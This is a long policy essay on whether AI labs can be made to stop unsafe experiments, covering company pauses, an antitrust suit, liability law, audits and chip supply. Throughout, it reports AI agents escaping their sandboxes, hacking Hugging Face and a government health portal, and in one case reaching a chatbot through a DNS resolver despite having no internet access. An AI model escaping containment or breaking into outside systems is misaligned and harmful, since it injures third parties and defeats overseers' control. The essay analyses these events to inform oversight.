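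Since the escape rate can't be zero, somebody has to decide how low it must be, and a reasonable limit would depend on how much damage an escape could do. One escape in a million runs might be tolerable for a model that can only post on an abandoned wiki, but reckless for one that could shut down hospitals. "Cannot be contained" could then mean that a lab cannot show that the chance of a harmful escape, over the runs it plans to make, is below the agreed limit.

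This would be much harder for a lab to evade than Huang's wording. On 7 July OpenAI restarted its tests with a model that had already broken out, on a service it had rebuilt the day before, and without the monitors that might have warned it. OpenAI could not have shown that the risk was low by any limit Hugging Face would have agreed to.

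## Can one company stop by itself?

Within weeks of that restart, in late July, OpenAI paused some of its training, and it did so again in September. No law required it to, and no rival had promised to wait. Anthropic withheld one model in April and put off training another in November. These decisions are the best test so far of Huang's claim that nobody forces a company to launch or run a system it believes to be unsafe.

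Showing that a company can afford to stop takes different evidence from showing that stopping makes the world safer while its rivals carry on.

### Holding back a release

In April Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, the company gave it to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, so customers would probably have paid for it. The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests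 to a weaker model.

The restriction did no obvious harm to Anthropic's business. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue exceeded 11.5 billion US dollars in the second quarter, compared with 6.7 billion for OpenAI, its main competitor. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for most of that quarter and might have earned more by selling it.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August over Astra, an unreleased model. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its own safety policy required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the "critical" threshold. With the right tools and access,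 the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra, with stronger safeguards, and by December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was its strongest public model.

Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve, as Amodei announced in his November essay. The company has set no end date for the pause, and its existing models remain on sale. OpenAI told Axios the same month that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but it did not announce a pause.

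None of this makes experiments safer. Holding back the release of Claude Mythos 5 would not have prevented its attack during the British test.

### Stopping training and tests

OpenAI's first pause in training followed the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let each part of the work resume once that part met new security rules. The pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, but on 18 August much of the work on Astra and the largest planned run were still on hold.

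Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on products also continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Liu adds that Sam Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later models.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the intrusion probably cost between 4 and 15 million dollars, which is very little for a company with an operating loss of 12.3 billion dollars in one quarter. The new monitoring is a more lasting expense and adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. The delay to research may have cost OpenAI more than the investigation or the monitoring.

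On 20 September, three days before Huang's interview with Klein was released, another OpenAI agent escaped. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent was working on a search task and was not supposed to have internet access. It found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use, and sent questions through it to a public chatbot. On 25 September OpenAI said it was again pausing the training of its most advanced models and would resume only after checking that it had closed the gap and attacking its own system to look for others.

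北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that this pause also covered evaluations and any use of the newest models with tools, while ChatGPT and the service for outside developers ran as usual. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened and planned to start a new one with more alignment work. It warned that it might have to pause again.

OpenAI had now done much of what Huang asked for. It stopped tests as well as training, and would not restart until a repair had held up under attack. In July it had restarted within days. But the escape happened after the August repairs, so it is harder to blame the summer's failures on carelessness alone.

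Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. The article concluded that, of the two companies, "neither is stopping". By late September, however, Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three escapes. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and pausing non-essential training.

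Anthropic took a larger step on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. More than 100 technical employees moved to safety work from the teams that make and run the models. Smaller-scale research continued, and customers kept access to the current models.

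Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It called this an experiment.

Investors did not seem to mind. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. The shares had dipped below their IPO price the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery.

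Huang is right that a lab can pause part of its work for a few weeks. OpenAI did so while its investors were complaining about slow revenue growth, the sort of pressure that supposedly makes pausing impossible. But nobody has tried a long stop, and the companies kept selling their existing models during the pauses. A year without training a new model would be much harder, because competitors would have time to win over the customers whose payments fund the company's other work.

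There is also reason to doubt that the companies would go that far voluntarily. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay selling shares to the public. The sale has since gone ahead.

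Outsiders also have to take a company's word for why it stopped. Liu cites online commenters who suspected that "paused for safety" could become a convenient excuse for a training run that was going badly. Embedded evaluators could tell whether a pause was really for safety, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

### How much time a lone stop buys

A lab that stops running its models protects the people those models might have attacked. OpenAI's newest models could not break into anything while they were not running with tools. The first pause also gave OpenAI time to get better at noticing escapes. In July it took twelve days to realise what its agents were doing online. In September, according to 北京商报, an automatic alert went off within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. Without any agreement with its rivals, one company can prevent the kind of harm Hugging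 Face suffered, which is the harm Huang was talking about.

The labs are more worried about when somebody will build AI that can take over AI research, or do something worse. One company stopping by itself has much less effect on that date. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, and the estimate comes from the group's model of how quickly AI will advance as it takes over more of the research. The range of outcomes is wide, and Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low.

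A six-week pause can set Anthropic back by only a few days because it put off one training run but kept doing research. Its researchers still have their current models, and whatever they discover before January can go into the delayed run. If the new model would have made research 6 per cent faster, to take an invented figure, going without it for 42 days would set research back by about two and a half days.

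By the same model, the 14-day wait does more, provided Anthropic keeps it up for the whole period in which AI takes over research. It applies to every new model, so the lost time accumulates. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

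| Wait before a new model helps with research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two sets of results are similar, but they don't independently confirm each other, because both would be wrong if the underlying model were wrong. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two", but on these figures even a 60-day wait gains about a third of a year.

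Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

How much a longer stop would gain depends on how far behind the others are. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public on 3 December. In October, Epoch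 AI put the gap in hacking at six to seven months. The labs have stronger models that they haven't released, so their true lead is probably longer.

If the leading lab closed tomorrow, a competitor would probably reach the same capabilities within months, or somewhat later if it had relied on copying the leader.

However, the estimate of two to three days counts only time, and Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to improve security and alignment. If its security work in December prevents thieves from stealing the next model's weights, the delay was worthwhile even if it hardly changed the date. But Paul Christiano thought such security work might take 6 to 12 months.

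A company that stops may also set an example for others. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practices. There is less evidence so far that pauses spread this way. Anthropic saw no need to copy OpenAI's August pause, and when it delayed its own training three months later, it gave its own reasons.

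Lifland and his colleagues do not think any single company can slow down enough. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

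### The alleged agreement and the lawsuit

A joint slowdown would gain more time than one company slowing down alone, but it may be illegal. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they filed the case in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow development, and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result.

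The plaintiffs say the companies largely reached the agreement on 12 September, the day Amodei published his first essay. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the essay. The plaintiffs say the coordination began with the employees' statement in July.

This is fairly thin evidence of a deal. Amodei proposed that companies slow down together, but he didn't put numbers on the proposal until November, and someone can agree with an essay without promising to act on it. The companies' next steps do not look like a joint slowdown either. OpenAI paused two weeks later because an agent had escaped, and Anthropic's delay came two months after that. Still, the plaintiffs do not need a signed contract, since a court can infer an agreement from what competitors say and do.

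When the Associated Press reported the case the next day, the nationwide class was only a proposal, and none of the four companies had responded to requests for comment.

The plaintiffs in the suit object to what they call the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety. On this point, they are close to Huang's view that control is each company's duty. OpenAI and Anthropic needed no antitrust exemption for any of their pauses.

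But Huang told Klein he was puzzled that companies would want such an exemption, and the suit is a good explanation. The plaintiffs filed it six days after Amodei's essay, before the companies had announced any common limit, so an executive who wants to discuss one with a competitor has reason to fear being sued. Amodei had expected this problem, and suggested in the first essay that the government mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise proposes "collective action among frontier labs", together with government measures to change their incentives.

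The suit could even discourage companies from pausing alone. If one of the four slows down now, the plaintiffs can cite it as evidence that the company is carrying out the alleged agreement. The company can defend itself by showing that it had its own reasons, as OpenAI and Anthropic could. The company would be unwise to say that it will slow down if the others do, although the others would need to hear that before joining in.

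An antitrust exemption may not be the best remedy, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves if Congress set the pace for all of them. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they don't object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

Amodei took this route in November when he outlined legislation. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he also rejected the other kind of relief that had puzzled Huang, an exemption from product liability. He wrote that companies should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with a new AI law. Unlike Huang, he thinks liability alone will not keep AI safe.

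## Is existing law enough to stop an unsafe lab?

Huang responded to calls for new AI rules by saying that existing laws should be applied. TechSpot interprets this to mean applying them when a company causes damage or releases a product irresponsibly. Existing law is easier to apply after a release, because much of the law on dangerous technology applies only once a product is sold. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal ran on models that OpenAI was still testing.

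### Harm done during an experiment

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product does, even if the manufacturer was careful. In the United States it generally falls on companies that sell or distribute the product. Courts used to doubt that software was a product, but that is changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to go ahead. This change does little to help the victim of an experiment, because OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed the research model that did most of the hacking. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product but gives manufacturers a defence if they never put the product on the market. Product liability therefore probably does not cover an unreleased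 model in either the United States or the European Union.

Negligence fits better because it doesn't depend on a sale. The victim has to show that the lab owed them a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable lab would have been, and so caused a kind of damage that the law compensates.

There is plenty of evidence of carelessness at OpenAI. California is suing the company on grounds other than negligence, but the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the state had singled the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging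 Face hack*). That reply would help OpenAI only a little in a negligence case. An American appeals court held in 1932 that tugboat owners were at fault for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be less careful than it should be.

The damage is harder to prove. In negligence cases, American courts often refuse to compensate financial loss when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and secure its systems, and a court might treat those costs as purely financial. A patient injured because an escaped agent shut down a hospital's computers would have a much stronger claim.

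Some activities, such as blasting, are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the resulting physical harm even if they weren't careless. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A lab that admitted, as Huang imagined, that there is just no way to contain its experiments would concede much of that test. Its lawyers would presumably advise against the admission, which is another reason not to expect any lab to meet Huang's condition explicitly.

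### Whose intent counts when an agent breaks in

Breaking into another company's computers is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. But prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, as saying he would not be looking at a charge under the law as it stands.

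Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued the opposite at a Senate hearing. He said that if you replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on what happened at OpenAI, they read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". He is right about how they would read, but replacing the agent with an employee also adds the intent that a prosecutor would otherwise lack. A company is usually responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit, because the law attributes the employee's intent to the company. The law doesn't recognise an AI agent as having any intent to attribute.

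*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, without making them legal persons, and that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law. A court could then find that an agent had acted illegally. But a court can't usefully fine or imprison software, so legislators would still have to decide when the developer pays.

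Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in cybersecurity and AI, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim not to have known. He thinks that after several incidents, another is at least "knowing". This is more persuasive morally than legally, because a lab can know that its agents sometimes hack outsiders without knowing that they will do so in a particular run. Over enough runs, the lab can be practically certain that it will happen in some of them. But a construction company that puts up hundreds of towers can be just as certain that somebody will get hurt, and prosecutors don't accuse it of knowingly hurting them. Taking such a risk without justification is usually called recklessness. A hacking law that covered reckless access by AI agents would fit the facts at OpenAI much better than the present one.

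Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a California law, in force since 1 January, under which a company that developed or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Losing that defense doesn't prove that the company acted knowingly, and California's hacking law also requires this, since it applies to someone who accesses a computer, or causes access to it, "knowingly and without permission".

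Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which is suing OpenAI under that law, therefore alleges that OpenAI's staff had either actual knowledge or "willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects. LASST has some evidence for this, since the staff on call let a suspicious test continue after the June alert. But if they honestly misunderstood the alert, as OpenAI's account suggests, they were careless rather than wilfully blind.

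### What followed the breaches

Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, 15 state attorneys general told it to preserve all its records of the incident. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the attorneys general specifically asked for notes an agent had left itself on escaping its controls. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight had violated consumer protection law, according to *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless".

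LASST sued OpenAI on 29 September. It doesn't own any of the computers that the agents attacked, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's argument that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. That may be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in a case brought by a doctors' association.

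LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI to "knowingly" access computers without authorisation or cause such access. OpenAI could accept that order and change nothing, since it denies ever having done so knowingly. LASST also requests a broader order against unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, which would matter more. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI has called the suit without merit.

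Hugging Face would be a more natural plaintiff, because California's hacking law lets the owner of a computer sue for its losses. It isn't a plaintiff in LASST's suit or in California's. Nvidia owns Hugging Face, so when Huang told the authorities to apply the law, his own company could have helped enforce it, though it would have had to sue a large customer.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about its testing and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than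 public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively and would continue to do so.

The state wants OpenAI's foundation and its operating company to each pay 2,500 dollars for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be 400,000 dollars, which OpenAI earned in about eight minutes in the second quarter. But courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, and with a million people the total would be 5 billion dollars. OpenAI could therefore owe far more for what it told the public about its sandboxes than for the escapes. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, notes that the state also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the alleged violations. Those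 would be hard to calculate because the research model was never for sale.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI over the Medicare breach (Associated Press, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). Australia's federal criminal code gives prosecutors a better chance than American law does, because it lets a court find intent or knowledge in a company whose "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated the offence. Prosecutors would still have to attribute the break-in to somebody acting for OpenAI. The damage was also limited: OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate data and file names (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*, 2026). In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised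 to a parliamentary committee and described new safety measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

None of these inquiries or lawsuits has led to a reported penalty yet. They are only a few months old, and lawsuits of this size normally take years.

### Why liability may deter too little

Even if a lab were always held liable for the harm it did, it could still have too little reason to be careful, because it can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article.

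If a lab with $100 billion in assets runs experiments that carry a 1 per cent chance each year of doing $500 billion of harm, the expected harm is $5 billion a year. The lab would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion, so its own expected payment is only $1 billion a year, and it has reason to spend no more than that on prevention. If a sandbox that removed the risk cost $2 billion a year, buying it would leave the world $3 billion better off but the lab $1 billion worse off.

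The gap grows with the size of the harm. If the disaster would do $5 trillion in damage, the expected loss rises to $50 billion a year, but the lab's expected payment is still $1 billion. A lab that caused human extinction would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to sue it. When the lab can afford to pay for the harm, its expected payment matches the expected loss, as Huang would want. A 5 per cent chance of $20 billion in damage, for example, costs both the world and the lab an expected $1 billion. Huang's point about "incredible" liability is therefore most convincing for accidents of moderate size, such as an agent shutting down a chain of hospitals.

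Liability has the opposite weakness with near misses. The Hugging Face intrusion did little known harm, so ordinary damages would be small, no matter how much worse it could have been. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages, which exceed the actual loss, when a minor accident reveals a risk of a catastrophe too large for the developer to pay for. In the example, the shortfall is 4 billion dollars a year, so if the lab could expect four minor accidents a year, an extra 1 billion dollars in damages for each would cover it. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, so an intrusion that cost its victim 10 million dollars would probably lead to less than 100 million dollars in punitive damages.

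#### Insurance, prison and shareholders

One reply is to make labs buy insurance. If a lab had to insure the full 500 billion, the insurer would charge at least 5 billion a year and would lower the price for a lab that could show its sandbox worked. The lab would then have the right incentive, and an insurer with money at stake would check its containment. But an insurer would be hard to find. American nuclear plants, the usual comparison, each carry about 500 million dollars of private insurance and would share the cost of a worse accident up to a total of roughly 16 billion. Even if an AI lab could buy three times that total, the expected payment in the example would rise only from 1 billion to less than 1.5 billion.

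The threat of prison deters executives however little their company owns. Proving intent is again the difficulty, but American law makes an exception for certain laws protecting public health and safety. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and had failed to. He was fined 250 dollars. The exception doesn't cover the hacking law, but Congress could create a similar offence for AI experiments, with a heavier penalty. That would put pressure on the people who decide whether a test continues, but it could also discourage them from asking questions whose answers might incriminate them.

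Huang mentioned shareholders, who have reason to fear a ruinous lawsuit. But the most they can lose is the value of their shares, so the company's assets limit their pressure in much the same way. A pension fund that owns part of nearly every large company is an exception, because the other 400 billion dollars of harm would also fall on the rest of its portfolio. Such funds have good reason to want the lab to spend more on containment than it would choose to.

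### Who could order a lab to stop

Even perfect liability would let the lab decide whether to stop. In the United States today, a court is the authority that could most plausibly make that decision instead. A judge who found that OpenAI's tests were a public nuisance could order the company to end the nuisance. That might require better sandboxes or, if nothing else would work, stopping tests of that kind.

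On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested a temporary injunction to keep OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. According to the motion, as quoted in *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such a restriction and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request.

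The motion is part of a suit filed in June (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* says the suit accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to crime and violence. That weakens the motion, because judges are supposed to fit an injunction to the wrong in the case, and a ban on unsafe model development is a strange remedy for what ChatGPT said to teenagers. California's suit is about the experiments, so it is a better basis for an order to stop them.

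The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, might also be able to stop an unsafe lab. It has required companies to delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. Those companies settled, but a frontier lab with more at stake might fight such an order.

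Newer laws deal with frontier AI specifically, but they mostly require information:

| Law | Safety framework or documentation | Incident reports | Outside examination | Power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Public framework | Within 15 days | None required | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Public framework | Within 72 hours | None required | None |
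| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Public framework | Required | Annual audit from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against these models since August 2026 | Documentation for regulators | Without undue delay | The European Commission can evaluate models | Can restrict or withdraw a model on the market |

The state laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 covers internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around its developer's oversight. Under the same law, a lab that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

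SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, which the Hugging Face intrusion did not. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers and the state could argue for a long time about whether those conditions were met. That may be why Bonta named the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, rather than SB 53, on the front of his complaint. This partly supports Huang, since the general laws turned out to be more useful to the state than the one written for AI.

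New York came closer to a law that could stop an unsafe lab. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. The prohibition applied only to deployment, so it would not have covered an experiment.

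The EU has the strongest power of the four. The Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For OpenAI, that would be about 800 million dollars at its second-quarter rate of revenue. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could withdraw ChatGPT's model from the European market while OpenAI continued to test a more dangerous one in California.

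No US federal law requires a frontier lab to have a licence, or lets an agency close one because its models keep escaping. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to change this, in addition to Bernie Sanders' ban on superintelligence:

- The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill of 269 pages, would require audits of the leading labs twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release in June.
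- A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

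Lieu's bill best fits the case of a model that has already escaped. But the department can only act on an emergency it knows about, and in July OpenAI itself did not know of one until the attack was over. The Senate draft probably lets the government block only releases. If so, it would not cover an unreleased research model.

None of this is likely to become law soon. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in September, and President Trump opposed regulation. The Congress elected in November is more willing to regulate, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would need to survive a presidential veto. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this as a chance for lighter rules. State courts will therefore probably remain the main American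 way to force a lab to stop for some time.

### What an audit could trigger

Huang and the labs come closest to agreeing on third-party audits. Huang proposed assessors modelled on financial auditors, and Amodei wants binding legislation that includes audits. Illinois will have third-party audits from 2028. Audits would address a gap in Huang's position, because prosecutors and courts can't apply the law to incidents they never hear about, and OpenAI did not disclose most of its roughly 80 incidents until Bonta's office asked.

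An audit could have consequences under existing law. If an auditor finds that a lab has broken its own safety framework, a state can use that finding as evidence for a penalty. If the auditor warns a lab in writing that agents can get out of its sandbox and the lab carries on, it will struggle to plead ignorance after the next escape, and claims of negligence or wilful blindness will be much stronger. Insurers could also refuse to cover the lab. A lab that has the choice therefore has a reason to avoid a thorough audit, because it is safer in court if nobody has told it about the flaw. That is a good argument for compulsory audits, which Huang has not clearly endorsed.

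An audit could not by itself stop a lab. A financial auditor cannot close a company either, but a stock exchange can delist a company that lacks audited accounts, and the company may also breach the terms of its loans. Exchanges and lenders set these consequences in advance. Nobody has set similar consequences for AI labs. A legislature could, for instance, forbid a lab to test a more capable model until an auditor had confirmed that the lab's containment met a set standard. This rule would apply before any harm occurred, and it would not depend on the lab admitting that it had no way to contain its experiments.

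Enforcing Huang's standard would require more frequent audits than the annual ones in Illinois. OpenAI repaired a sandbox in July and its agents promptly escaped it, and an audit in June would not have tested that repair. Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could recheck a sandbox after every repair. But they would come under much more pressure to approve it if their refusal stopped the lab's work, particularly if the lab chose and paid them. American accounting had that problem until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and discipline them when they fail.

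## Could Nvidia stop a lab by withholding chips?

A chip supplier doesn't need a court order or a new law to stop selling to a lab. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Huang in London on 14 October whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied, according to The Straits Times.

He then heavily qualified the answer. He said Nvidia would talk to the company first, that it doesn't run other people's companies, and that "there's a limit to the judgment" it applies to how they use its general-purpose technology. The same processor can forecast the weather or run an agent that is trying to escape its sandbox, and Nvidia can't tell from an order which use the buyer intends.

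Huang also thought people worried too much about AI. He wanted the industry to speed up work on containment and monitoring, and he concluded that "we should accelerate AI technology" because AI can do the monitoring. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*, points out that Nvidia is building a team to vet agents before companies deploy them. Nvidia expects customers to use more agents once they trust them, which would require more chips.

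Huang did not say what counts as unsafe AI, who at Nvidia would decide, or on what evidence. A lab might be unsafe because its sandbox leaks or because it keeps testing after a warning, and an outsider would need different records to establish each. His word "hypothetical" suggests that he did not consider OpenAI an unsafe customer, even though its agents had by then broken into Hugging Face and another agent had escaped in September. Either his threshold is very high or he was satisfied with OpenAI's pauses and repairs.

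Neither the Bloomberg interview nor Dina's article names a customer that Nvidia has refused on safety grounds. The nearest precedent Dina gives is a list of approved buyers that Nvidia drew up in 2025 for Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, which excluded more than half of its previous customers in the region. Nvidia presumably wanted to keep chips from reaching China in breach of American export rules. It can evidently turn away many customers, but it is much easier to check who a buyer is than whether a lab's experiments are safe.

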